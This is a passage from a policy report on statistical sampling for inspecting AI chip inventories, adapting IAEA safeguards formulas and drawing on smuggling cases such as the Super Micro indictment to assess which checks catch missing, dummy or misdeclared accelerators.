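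*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) finds the same pattern in audits of datasets. If auditors open a random tenth of the records, the probability of catching at least one of fifty bad records is above 0.99, but the probability of catching a single bad record is only 0.10. The paper treats these as chances of selection, which equal chances of detection only if the reviewer recognises the defect or counts a record that nobody can produce as a failure. A chip inspector would also need to count missing items as failures, because an operator who cannot produce a selected chip may claim that it is away for repair.

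When samples are small, the IAEA formula makes them slightly larger than necessary. Krieger and Burr report in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation gives a sample at most three items smaller in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards. For the 71 chips in the example, the reduction is one chip. For M = 10^26, six chips are enough instead of eight, which could matter if each test takes days.

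### A published calculation for smuggled chips

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) recommended that the US Bureau of Industry and Security keep a registry of exported chips and inspect a random selection. For a stock of 1 million chips, it calculated that 229 inspections would give 90 per cent confidence that nobody had smuggled more than 10,000, roughly the number in a large training cluster. The IAEA formula gives 231 for the same case.

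To maintain that confidence for every six-month period, the bureau would need about 460 inspections a year. CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost about $11 million a year, almost all of it for staff and offices. Each further inspection would add only about $200.

A significant quantity of 10,000 chips fits poorly with the same paper's limit on tolerable smuggling, which was ideally tens or hundreds of chips a year. If smugglers took 1,000 chips, a sample of 229 would have only about a 20 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If they took 100, the chance would be about 2 per cent. Detecting a loss of 100 chips with 90 per cent confidence would take about 23,000 inspections every six months, or 46,000 a year, and the programme could handle only 30,000 a year. At $200 each, the inspections would cost about $9 million a year, not counting any new offices.

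The registry would therefore be good at detecting a large diversion but poor at enforcing CNAS's preferred limit. It may still be worthwhile, because an operation that steals a few hundred chips at a time would need years to equip a large cluster, and inspectors would get a new chance to detect it in each period.

### Falsifying part of a chip's declared compute

So far a false chip has meant a missing one. An operator could instead leave every chip in place and secretly use some of its time, so that only a fraction γ of the work declared for it is missing. More chips must then take part. For M = 10^25 in the hall of 100,000:

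| γ | D | n | Most that the whole hall could supply (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,251 | 71 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 0.5 | 6,502 | 36 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 0.05 | 65,016 | 4 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 0.02 | Not reachable | None | 6.2 × 10^24 |

At γ = 0.05 the operator has to misuse about two chips in three, so inspectors need to sample only four chips to be fairly sure of selecting a misused one. At γ = 0.02 the operator could misuse every chip in the hall and still fall short of M. The smallest γ that can reach M in this hall is about 0.033, so inspectors don't need a test that detects anything smaller. In a stock of a million chips, the smallest γ is about 0.003. Larger stocks therefore require more precise tests as well as larger samples.

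A sample of four is useful only if the test can detect a 5 per cent gap. A test like the one described earlier for plutonium containers, with a scatter of 5 per cent and an alarm at a 15 per cent shortfall, would detect a 5 per cent gap only about 2 times in 100. With four chips, inspectors would have about a 6 per cent chance of catching the operator. Testing 155 chips would bring that chance back to 90 per cent, but about one in five inspections of an honest operator's hall would then produce a false alarm.

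When chips are swapped, using γ to calculate D can make the sample too small. If a diverter replaces each H100 with an A100, γ is 0.68, which gives D = 4,749 and a sample of 49. But each swap gives the diverter a complete H100, so 3,251 swaps are enough to reach M. With that many swaps, a sample of 49 has about an 80 per cent chance of including a swapped chip. The inspector should calculate D from what the diverter gains, which keeps the sample at 71.

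A sample sized to detect missing chips can also be too small to detect understatement. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 A100s. To steal enough A100s for 10^25 operations, a diverter would have to remove 10,305, so a sample of 23 is enough. If some of the chips are actually H100s, each one adds 677 TFLOP/s of undeclared capacity, more than twice an A100's declared rate. The operator then needs only 4,749 false entries to reach the same total, and inspectors need to test 49 chips.

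### When the test misses a false chip

The sample sizes above guarantee only selection. If the identification probability is q, only about qD of the false chips count for the purpose of detection. With 71 chips and D = 3,251:

| Identification probability | Detection probability | Sample needed for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 per cent | 71 |
| 0.9 | 88 per cent | 79 |
| 0.5 | 69 per cent | 142 |
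| 0.2 | 37 per cent | 355 |

Inspectors can make up for a mediocre test by sampling more chips, because the few hundred needed are still a tiny fraction of those in the hall. This would not work for the spent-fuel store, where even a test of all 1,000 assemblies would detect the loss of two only 75 per cent of the time at q = 0.5.

The last column assumes that the test fails independently on each chip, as it does when random noise hides the gap. But a deliberate disguise may work on every chip. If an operator has software that makes an A100 report itself as an H100, and the inspector only reads what the chip reports, q is 0 and no sample is large enough, so a different kind of test would help more than a larger sample.

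### Dividing one sample among several tests

The nested plans of the IAEA, with quick tests on many items and precise ones on a few, would also save time with chips.

Suppose the inspectors of the hall have three tests. A quick test recognises a chip that lacks at least half of its declared compute, a longer one recognises a gap of 5 per cent, and a very precise one recognises anything down to the 3.3 per cent limit. The largest gap that a test misses determines how many chips need the next one. For M = 10^25:

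- All 71 chips get the quick test, which is enough to detect missing chips.
- A random 36 of those 71 also get the longer test, because the quick test misses gaps just under 50 per cent.
- A random 4 of those 36 also get the most precise test, because the longer test misses gaps just under 5 per cent.

If the tests took five minutes, an hour and a day, the whole plan would need about six days of testing, compared with 71 days if every chip got the precise test. A cheat gains nothing by mixing methods. If half of M came from missing chips and half from chips missing just under half their compute, which would pass the quick test, the plan would still have about a 91 per cent chance of detecting the cheating.

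The plan fails if inspectors overestimate what a test can detect. For example, if the quick test detects dead chips but not A100s declared as H100s, inspectors can find swaps only among the 36 chips given the longer test. Their chance of finding at least one of 3,251 swapped chips then drops to about 70 per cent.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a simpler, two-level arrangement in which inspectors would screen chips by serial number and confirm with attestation. In attestation, a powered-on chip proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key. The paper does not specify how many chips should get each test. Both tests check identity, so a genuine chip whose use is hidden would pass them.

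Nuclear inspectors have found that where they use a precise test can matter as much as how many tests they run. In *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981) modelled factories that turn low-enriched uranium into reactor fuel. Workers press the uranium into pellets, load the pellets into metal rods and bundle the rods into assemblies. The inspection plan combined precise measurements of some pellets, scans of some rods and yes-or-no tests of assemblies.

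With enough yes-or-no tests, this plan could detect gross defects with 95 per cent probability. Partial and bias defects were harder to detect. The inspectors' analysis of pellets had a random error of about 0.12 per cent, but once the pellets were inside a rod, inspectors had to rely on a scan with an error of 1 per cent. Reardon and colleagues concluded that inspectors probably could not detect small thefts after loading without an additional measure such as camera surveillance.

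Chip inspectors would have a similar problem if an operator allowed long performance tests only before installation. A precise test would show that the chip was genuine, but the operator could replace or misuse it later.

### Picking servers, then chips

Inspectors may find it awkward to visit 71 chips scattered at random and might prefer to pick servers first. The hall has 12,500 servers with eight chips each. If inspectors pick 71 servers at random and then one random chip in each, every chip has the same chance of selection as before.

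Checking one randomly chosen chip slot in each of 71 randomly chosen servers gives about a 90 per cent chance of selecting a false chip, whether the false chips are clustered or spread out. If the diverter has emptied about 406 whole servers, each randomly chosen server has about a 3.3 per cent chance of being empty. If the diverter has instead taken a single chip from each of 3,251 servers, a random server has a 26 per cent chance of missing a chip, and the inspector has a one-in-eight chance of picking the affected slot, which again gives about 3.3 per cent.

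Testing every chip in nine servers, 72 chips in all, would be less work. If a diverter took one chip per server, this would give the inspector a slightly better chance, about 93 per cent, of selecting an affected chip. If the diverter emptied whole servers, the chance would be only about 26 per cent, because the inspector would in effect have checked nine places instead of 71. A diverter would probably prefer to take whole servers, since they are easier to move and sell than individual chips.

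When sites differ in size, inspectors have to sample larger sites more often. Suppose an operator has one site with 90,000 chips and another with 10,000, and the inspectors toss a coin to decide which site to take each of their 71 chips from. A diverter who knows this will take all 3,251 chips from the larger site, where each chip is less likely to be selected, and the inspectors' chance of picking at least one missing chip falls to about 73 per cent. Choosing the larger site nine times in ten restores that chance to 90 per cent.

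Grunewald states the same condition explicitly in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, which proposes that exporters' customers hire accredited auditors to visit data centres, count the servers and examine a few closely. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if sites with more chips get more visits. This aim is stricter than CNAS's because it concerns the loss of any one chip. The unit of work is also larger, since one inspection can cover a whole building.

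### Halls with several models of chip

The IAEA formula assumes that every item in a stratum contains the same amount of material. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, examined what happens when the amount varies between nuclear items and a diverter takes all the material from as few items as possible. The number of falsified items then depends on which ones the diverter picks, so a sample size based on the average amount can be wrong.

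Chip models differ greatly in performance. Suppose half of the hall's 100,000 chips are H100s and half are A100s, and M is 10^25. An inspector who uses the average rate of 650.5 TFLOP/s will calculate D = 4,943 and test 47 chips. But a diverter who takes only H100s needs just 3,251 of them, so the chance that the inspector's sample includes at least one diverted chip is about 79 per cent.

The remedy is to treat each model as its own stratum:

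| Stratum | N | D | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50,000 | 3,251 | 36 |
| A100 | 50,000 | 10,305 | 12 |

The total is 48 chips, one more than before, and the selection probability is at least 90 per cent whichever model the diverter takes. The increase is so small because the inspectors have moved their effort to the chips that a diverter would want most.

Chips are grouped into strata by declared model, so an operator can influence which stratum a chip falls in. An H100 declared as an A100 would be in a stratum with a sample of 12 chips instead of 36. Inspectors who suspect that H100s have been declared as A100s should therefore size the A100 sample to detect them, which would raise it to about 25 chips.

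### Shavit's calculation for training runs

The best-known sampling calculation for AI chips, in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), is meant to detect forbidden training runs, not to check inventories. Each chip's built-in software would save a fingerprint of the contents of its memory at random moments. A training run stores the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in the memory of the chips it uses. An inspector who found one fingerprint from a run could require the operator to produce records that explain it.

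The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] × T_m/T

- p is the desired chance of catching the run.
- H is the size of the training run in FLOP.
- a is the number of operations that one chip performs per day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips that the operator has.
- f is the average number of fingerprints that a chip saves per day.
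- T_m is the length of the monitoring period in days.

Most of this corresponds to the inventory formula. H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, so it corresponds to D, and C corresponds to N. The identification probability is 1 − e^(−f·T_m), the chance that a chip used in the run has saved at least one fingerprint. With one fingerprint every ten days and a 30-day period, it is about 95 per cent. The last factor divides the work among several inspections if the run lasts longer than one period.

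Shavit assumes that the operator uses every chip at its full rate and loses nothing by dividing the work among them. Both assumptions favour the operator because they reduce the number of chips in the run. For a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and an operator with 100,000 H100s, the paper's table gives 771 inspections a year at p = 0.9, or about 63 a month. The equation gives 758. The table's figure seems to come from the simpler approximation n ≈ 2.3 N/D, with a correction for chips without a fingerprint.

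The 63 chips a month are close to the 71 in the inventory example because both operators need between 3,000 and 4,000 chips. The inventory example assumes lower utilisation but a longer run. Unlike the inspectors in that example, Shavit's return every month because they want to catch a run within 30 days of its end.

The paper also finds that an operator gains little by training slowly on fewer chips. Each inspection is then less likely to include a chip from the run, but more inspections take place before the run ends. These effects nearly cancel, so training for up to 100 times as long reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Repeated inspections also help detect a lasting diversion. In the example hall, a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 802 chips, but four quarterly samples of 71 would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Detection may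 be delayed, however, because the first inspection has only about a 44 per cent chance. Using more chips for less time does not help the operator either, because the same total number of fingerprints is spread over more chips.

An inventory check and Shavit's check define a false item differently. A genuine H100 in the right slot with the right serial number passes an inventory check, but it can still prove a violation in Shavit's. His inspectors would start by matching the serial number, partly to confirm that the operator has not resold the chip, so one visit could serve both checks. Shavit's check requires much more from the operator, including trusted software on every chip and stored records of each training run. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and Shavit expects that some chips would have to be exempt because they do other scientific work.

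The guarantee also applies only to runs of at least 2H. A fingerprint from the first H operations does not prove that a run reached the limit, because the operator could have stopped before then. Inspectors who want to catch a run of 10^25 operations would have to set H at half that, which roughly doubles the sample.

Shavit estimated that it would take about 232,000 inspections a year worldwide to catch a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each about three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with 280 at the IAEA in 2021. With the more recent count of 20.2 million chips and the same assumption about speed, the number of inspections and the number of inspectors would both about double.

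## What smuggling cases and failure records show about false inventories

The sample sizes so far apply only if a test has some chance of detecting a false item. That chance may have been close to zero in the inspections described in a New York criminal case. Prosecutors allege that smugglers sent real AI servers to China and showed inspectors thousands of labelled replicas instead.

### The Super Micro case

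In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that between 2024 and 2025 a company in Southeast Asia, which the court papers call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and claimed to be their final user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the licence that US law requires.

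The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought. The department says at least about $510 million worth of servers were diverted in one period, between late April and mid-May 2025.

As Company-1's orders grew, suspicious compliance staff at Super Micro put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

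The dummies were non-working copies of Super Micro's servers. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of them where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases, including a rented warehouse that Super Micro audited in August 2025. Some of the same dummies reappeared for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce that December. Before the inspectors came, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and fix them to the dummies and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the stickers came from genuine products.

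The Justice Department has not said how many servers either inspection covered. The reported figure of 2,107 inspected servers is in neither of its two press releases and is best treated as unconfirmed. The releases also differ on how much hardware went to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* quotes an FBI official as saying "hundreds of servers", but the Manhattan prosecutors' version quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities". Hundreds would be a low count for $510 million, since even 999 servers would have to cost more than $510,000 each.

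The department also has not explained what exposed the scheme. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that the company's compliance function apparently did not detect it. The scheme may have fooled the Commerce officer at the December inspection, or the inspection may have taken place because investigators already had doubts. Prosecutors filed the indictment about three months later, which fits either account.

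Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that his sentencing is set for September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. As of mid-November 2026, Liaw was pleading not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that an independent review had found its current senior management unaware of the alleged scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not prove every detail of the indictment or settle the case against Liaw and Chang.

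### What a label check can find

A dummy server is a gross defect that anyone could recognise by trying to use it. But if the dummy is well labelled, an inspector who only compares its sticker with the list will find that they match. The identification probability of this check is then close to zero, and a larger sample cannot make up for that.

If all 2,000 servers in a warehouse are dummies, an inspector who reads every label will still record 2,000 matches, but trying to run a program on any one server will reveal the fraud.

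Reading more labels helps catch careless forgers. If one sticker in 1,000 has a visible mistake, an inspector who reads all 2,000 has about an 86 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake, compared with 7 per cent for an inspector who reads 71. Moving genuine stickers with a hair dryer removes most of the risk of being caught this way, because the numbers, print and paper are all real.

Serial numbers that a server reports through its software are not much harder to fake. OODA Loop, summarising an earlier press report on smuggling in Southeast Asia, describes customers who copied the serial numbers of Super Micro servers onto other machines, and smugglers who changed the numbers in the operating system. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* reports that five people involved in smuggling claimed to have evaded detection during recent Super Micro inspections.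 These claims are anonymous and come from people with reason to boast, but they describe the same weakness as the indictment.

The alleged deception was also easier because Company-1 was supposed to be storing its servers, so an inspector would not have expected to see them running. If a declaration allows "in storage" as a condition, an operator can assign it to the items it least wants inspectors to switch on. Stored servers therefore need a separate stratum and a test that does not depend on their labels, such as opening them or powering them up.

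A "friendly" auditor could pass a dummy under any test. The identification probability therefore depends on the inspector as well as the instrument, and in this case the people under inspection allegedly influenced who inspected them.

### False goods and false papers

In the Super Micro case, smugglers allegedly put real labels on fake goods. In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation the Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors alleged that workers in US warehouses replaced the labels on real Nvidia chips with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan, before export. Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal* reports that a Houston company in the same investigation used falsified shipping documents to smuggle more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025, but the relabelling allegations concerned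 other defendants.

A relabelled chip in a shipment is an undeclared transfer, not a gross, partial or bias defect, because nobody has declared it as an accelerator. It would become an inventory defect only if it appeared on an operator's list. For example, if a data centre in Texas still declared an H100 that had been shipped out under another brand's name, the empty slot would be a gross defect, and an inspector could find it there without seeing the shipment.

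Malaysian customs twice seized servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur International Airport in 2026. On 5 June officers found 72 units, worth about $13 million, declared as computer components. On 15 October they found 30 more, worth over $12 million, declared as ordinary electronic goods. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that customs suspects one network was involved in both cases. The type of chip, the country of manufacture and the final destination were still unknown in late October, and the seizures alone do not prove that anyone committed a crime.

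The two shipments appear to have contained different equipment, since the October servers were worth about $400,000 each and the June units about $180,000. The earlier shipment may have held older chips or fewer chips per server. Both were undeclared transfers, and sampling a declared inventory could have exposed them only if the inventory still listed the servers.

Smugglers can also describe the hardware correctly and lie about the buyer. Singapore has been investigating potential false declarations over server purchases since February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. Naming a false end user does not change the amount of compute in an entry, so the entry can still match the hardware on the day of delivery. The entry becomes a gross defect once the servers leave and the declaration is not updated.

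In another case, serial numbers in a regulatory filing helped to trace a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, which a Shanghai company had pledged as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* reports that Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, matched the numbers to a rack it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 under a contract that banned resale. NewsBricks is a minor outlet, and Gigabyte has so far only asked its customer to explain. If the customer still declared the rack, all 72 chips would be gross defects.

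Serial numbers are weak evidence that an item is present, but they are useful for showing that it is somewhere else. A sticker bearing that rack's serial number in a Malaysian warehouse would have proved little about where the rack was. The same number in a Chinese loan filing was informative because the borrower had no reason to assign it to a machine that did not exist. Inspectors can use serial numbers this way if they have records from lenders, repair shops and other sites to compare with the declaration.

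### How many chips have gone missing

The defect count D was 3,251 chips for a hall of 100,000 H100s and a forbidden training run of 10^25 FLOP. At eight chips per server, that is 407 servers. They would cost roughly $100 million to $200 million if each server costs between $250,000 and $500,000, an assumed range that covers the October seizure in Malaysia.

By this measure, the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment would be 2.5 to 5 times D, delivered in a few weeks. The $160 million in the Houston case would be close to D. The two Malaysian seizures totaled 102 servers, or 816 chips if each server held eight, a quarter of D. A single large smuggling operation can therefore reach a significant quantity of this size, but the shipments customs officers find at an airport may be well below it.

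Estimates of the total are much larger, and they rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Source | Basis | Estimate | Multiple of 3,251 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | Its own estimate for smuggling to China in 2024 alone | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 | 3 at the low end, 43 at the median |
| US officials, as Engadget relays from Bloomberg | Unnamed officials' view, after reports of planned data centres with room for 115,000 restricted chips | 115,000 or more chips | 35 or more |
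| Epoch AI | Compilation of allegations, to the end of 2025 | Almost 300,000 H100-equivalents | 92 |

The three figures measure different things. The CNAS figure covers one year, while Epoch AI's covers several and counts capacity instead of individual chips. The officials' figure began as the number of chips that data centres in western China could house, and a plan to house chips doesn't prove that the data centres have them. Even so, the low end of the CNAS range is three times D.

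D is the number of chips that one organisation would have to bring together for 90 days. Smuggled chips go to many buyers, some of whom use them to run finished models for customers, so China could not necessarily have carried out 92 forbidden training runs at once.

A random sample would easily pick up a loss on this scale if the chips were on a common list. Suppose a world register listed the 20.2 million frontier chips counted in *How to Catch a GPU*, and 300,000 of its entries, or one in 67, were false. A random sample of about 155 entries would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. No such register exists, and even if it did, an inspector who read only the labels on the sampled chips could miss every false entry.

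Comparing a buyer's total purchases with its data-centre capacity can reveal a large diversion without any sampling. Engadget, citing Bloomberg, identifies Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and reports that officials believed it lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity its purchases would have needed. That figure is plausible, because at the prices assumed above, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 to 10,000 servers, which would draw 50 to 100 megawatts at about 10 kilowatts each. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

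Nvidia denied that this should have been a warning. It argued that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity and that companies use servers to raise money for data-centre space. An honest company can buy hardware before it has a building, so the gap between purchases and power capacity is a reason to inspect a site but does not prove diversion by itself.

### Mismatches in an honest inventory

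When accelerators break and technicians replace them, the declared inventory is wrong until somebody updates it. An inspector needs to know how many such mismatches to expect before interpreting one.

Published failure rates vary widely. In the study of 1,056 GPUs cited earlier, staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. Those 220 faults are equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips a year.

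The supercomputing centre counted chip replacements, while Meta counted interruptions to a job. A restart can clear some faults without a new chip, so Meta's figure is closer to an upper estimate of replacements from those two causes. Neither study covers the newest chips, whose rates could differ.

If an honest operator has 100,000 accelerators and updates its inventory once a month, the number of wrong serial numbers is highest just before each update. It is also higher if technicians replace the whole server when one accelerator fails, because eight serial numbers then change instead of one.

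| Yearly fault rate | Accelerators replaced per fault | Mismatches just before the update | Chance that a sample of 71 includes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 per cent | 1 | 38 | 3 per cent |
| 0.45 per cent | 8 | 300 | 19 per cent |
| 9 per cent | 1 | 750 | 41 per cent |
| 9 per cent | 8 | 6,000 | 99 per cent |

An inspector who arrives at a random time in the month would find about half as many honest mismatches. Even then, in all four cases, the chance of finding one in a sample of 71 would exceed 1 per cent, which the IAEA gives as an example of a low false-alarm probability. In the last case there would be about 3,000 honest mismatches, nearly as many as the 3,251 falsified chips that the sample is meant to detect.

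Unrecorded server moves add to the total number of mismatches. Operators do not usually publish how often they move servers, but if technicians moved one server in 100 in a month without updating the list, 1,000 accelerators would be listed in the wrong place. These mismatches are easier to resolve because the missing serial number turns up elsewhere in the same hall.

Tolerating a single mismatch and raising the alarm at two would weaken the inspection and still leave many false alarms. In a hall with 750 honest mismatches, a sample of 71 would produce a false alarm about 10 per cent of the time. If the operator had also removed 3,251 chips, the chance of an alarm would be about 78 per cent, below the 90 per cent that the sample was designed for.

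Faster record-keeping works better. If the operator recorded each replacement within a day, and each fault involved one accelerator, the 9 per cent rate would leave about 25 mismatches at any time, and the chance of finding one in a sample of 71 would fall below 2 per cent. The operator would have to make these entries before learning which items the inspectors had picked, because otherwise it could invent a repair for any chip it could not show them.

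An operator could also use repairs as a cover story over a longer period, for example by removing 3,251 chips in a year and reporting them all as failures. At a true failure rate of 0.45 per cent, that would raise the year's reported failures from 450 to about 3,700, an eightfold increase that should attract attention. At a true rate of 9 per cent, reported failures would rise from 9,000 to about 12,250, which the operator might blame on a bad batch or a hot summer. Reliable failure statistics for each chip model would make this excuse harder to use. Inspectors could also ask to see the broken chips before they are destroyed, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides.

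Checking serial numbers alone can therefore make an honest site look more suspicious than a fraudulent one. An honest data centre that updates its records slowly would show hundreds of mismatches, while a warehouse of carefully labelled dummies would show none.

### What detected cases leave out

The known cases came to light in many ways, such as customs officers opening shipments and a manufacturer recognising serial numbers in a loan filing. US authorities also hid tracking devices in the packaging of some server shipments and sometimes inside the servers, according to sources cited in TechRepublic's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. These methods find smugglers who use a watched route, attract an investigator or leave a document that others can read, so they do not select chips at random.

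The proportion of diversions that go undetected is unknown and cannot be estimated from the seizures alone. A rise in seizures could mean more smuggling, better policing or both. If Malaysian customs intercepted one shipment in two, its two seizures would imply about four shipments, and if it intercepted one in a hundred, they would imply about 200.

The same bias affects which kinds of defect are discovered. All of these cases involve whole servers or chips in the wrong place. None involves an A100 declared as an H100, or a genuine chip that did undeclared work for 5 per cent of the month. Smugglers have little reason to do undeclared work, because they earn money by selling hardware. But inspectors who read labels and count boxes would miss both defects, so the lack of such cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

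A state trying to evade a treaty might also behave differently from a smuggler. It would not need a broker or a loan secured on the hardware, and it could pass false serial numbers through its own customs service. The court cases are better evidence of what is possible than of what a well-resourced government would do.

Random inspections with a reliable test could put an upper limit on the number of undetected false entries, which no number of prosecutions can do. If inspectors tested 1,000 chips drawn at random from a register and found all of them genuine, they could be 90 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.23 per cent of the entries were false. In a register of 20.2 million chips, up to about 46,000 entries could still be false, which is 14 times D.

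## Checks for missing and dummy accelerators

Checks for missing and dummy accelerators range from counting boxes to timing a chip's response over a network. No published trial appears to report how often inspectors recognise a dummy, so the entries in this table are judgements. The dummies considered here are replicas with genuine labels.

| Check | Missing server | Dummy that does not work | Dummy that forwards questions to a real chip elsewhere | Real chip borrowed and relabelled |
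|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting servers | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Reading serial numbers | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Opening the server | Found | Usually found | Usually found | Missed |
| Switching it on | Found | Found | Missed, unless the inspector disconnects the network | Missed |
| Asking the chip to sign a message | Found | Found | Missed, unless the inspector disconnects the network | Found |
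| Timing the signed answer | Found | Found | Found if the real chip is far away | Found |

### Power and cooling capacity

An inspector can make a weaker check than any of these without entering the hall, by estimating how much electricity the declared chips would need and comparing it with the power and cooling available at the site. The site's figures come from transformer ratings, the electricity contract and the capacity of the chillers.

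At about 10 kW per server, the example hall's 12,500 servers draw 125 MW at full load. Cooling and electrical losses might add 20 per cent, bringing the total to 150 MW. If the site's connection supplies only 100 MW, it can run about 67,000 of its 100,000 declared H100s at full load, and the operator has to explain the other 33,000. Almost all the electricity becomes heat, so the cooling system sets a separate limit. If the chillers can remove only 80 MW of heat, the hall can run only 64,000 chips at full load, however large its connection.

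The comparison can reveal only large discrepancies because its assumptions are imprecise. If a busy server draws 8 to 10.2 kW and the overhead is 10 to 40 per cent, a 150 MW site could run between 84,000 and 136,000 H100s. Removing the 3,251 chips needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP would reduce the site's power demand by about 5 MW, or 3 per cent, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The check would miss even the removal of a third of the chips if it happened after the hall was built, because the transformers and chillers would still be there.

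Checking capacity is therefore most useful when a buyer may never have had enough space. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a non-profit research group, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. At the server prices assumed earlier, that hardware would need 92 to 184 MW, not counting cooling. In April a Malaysian landlord ended a contract with Megaspeed and reassigned 68.4 MW of capacity. The gap might only mean that Megaspeed rented space elsewhere, so an inspector would next ask for a list of its other sites.

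### Counting servers and reading serial numbers

To count servers, inspectors walk along the racks and compare the occupied slots with the operator's map. With four servers per rack, the example hall has 3,125 racks. At 20 seconds per rack, one person could count all the servers in about 17 hours, so a small team could finish in a day without sampling. They would notice 407 empty slots, but not replicas or accelerators missing from inside a server.

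*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips and then install cameras to ensure that declared chips do not leave. Inspectors could start as soon as they have access, because the method needs no new technology. But the cameras would only show whether anyone had moved the chips, so they would not reveal dummies included in the first count.

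Auditors could also direct a walkthrough by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes this as cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, for instance with AI-generated video.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. A complete count would be useful, but his statement doesn't explain how Nvidia counted them, and Nvidia has an interest in finding that its customer still has the chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List in November, which restricts exports to listed companies.

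Reading serial numbers takes longer, perhaps half a minute per server with a scanner. An inspector can read the number on the case, on the parts inside or in the server's software. A forger can copy the number in any of these places, as the Super Micro case suggests.

Serial numbers are more useful before the visit, when inspectors can compare them with other declarations and ask the manufacturer whether it issued each one. These checks would detect invented numbers, but would miss numbers copied from real servers unless those servers appeared in another declaration.

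### Opening a server and switching it on

An inspector can check whether a server contains eight accelerator modules or an empty tray by asking the operator to shut it down, slide it out and remove the cover. This might take half an hour per server, so one team would need about four and a half working days to examine 71 servers. The check would immediately expose an empty replica, but a better replica might contain broken accelerators or copies of their large metal heat sinks. The inspector cannot see the chip without removing the heat sink, which could damage the chip.

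Shutting down 71 servers for half an hour each loses 284 of the hall's 72 million monthly chip-hours. However, a training run that uses thousands of chips together may stop when one server goes offline. Meta's Llama 3 run continued despite almost eight unexpected interruptions a day, so an operator could probably tolerate a few planned ones.

Switching a server on is a stronger test. The inspector disconnects it from the network so that it cannot send calculations to a real accelerator elsewhere, starts it from an agreed copy of the software, and checks that eight accelerators appear. Each accelerator then runs a short calculation on numbers the inspector has just chosen, and the inspector compares the results with answers computed on a separate machine.

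These checks would almost certainly catch a non-working dummy, but they would miss an A100 declared as an H100. Detecting that substitution requires a performance benchmark, which measures how fast the chip works.

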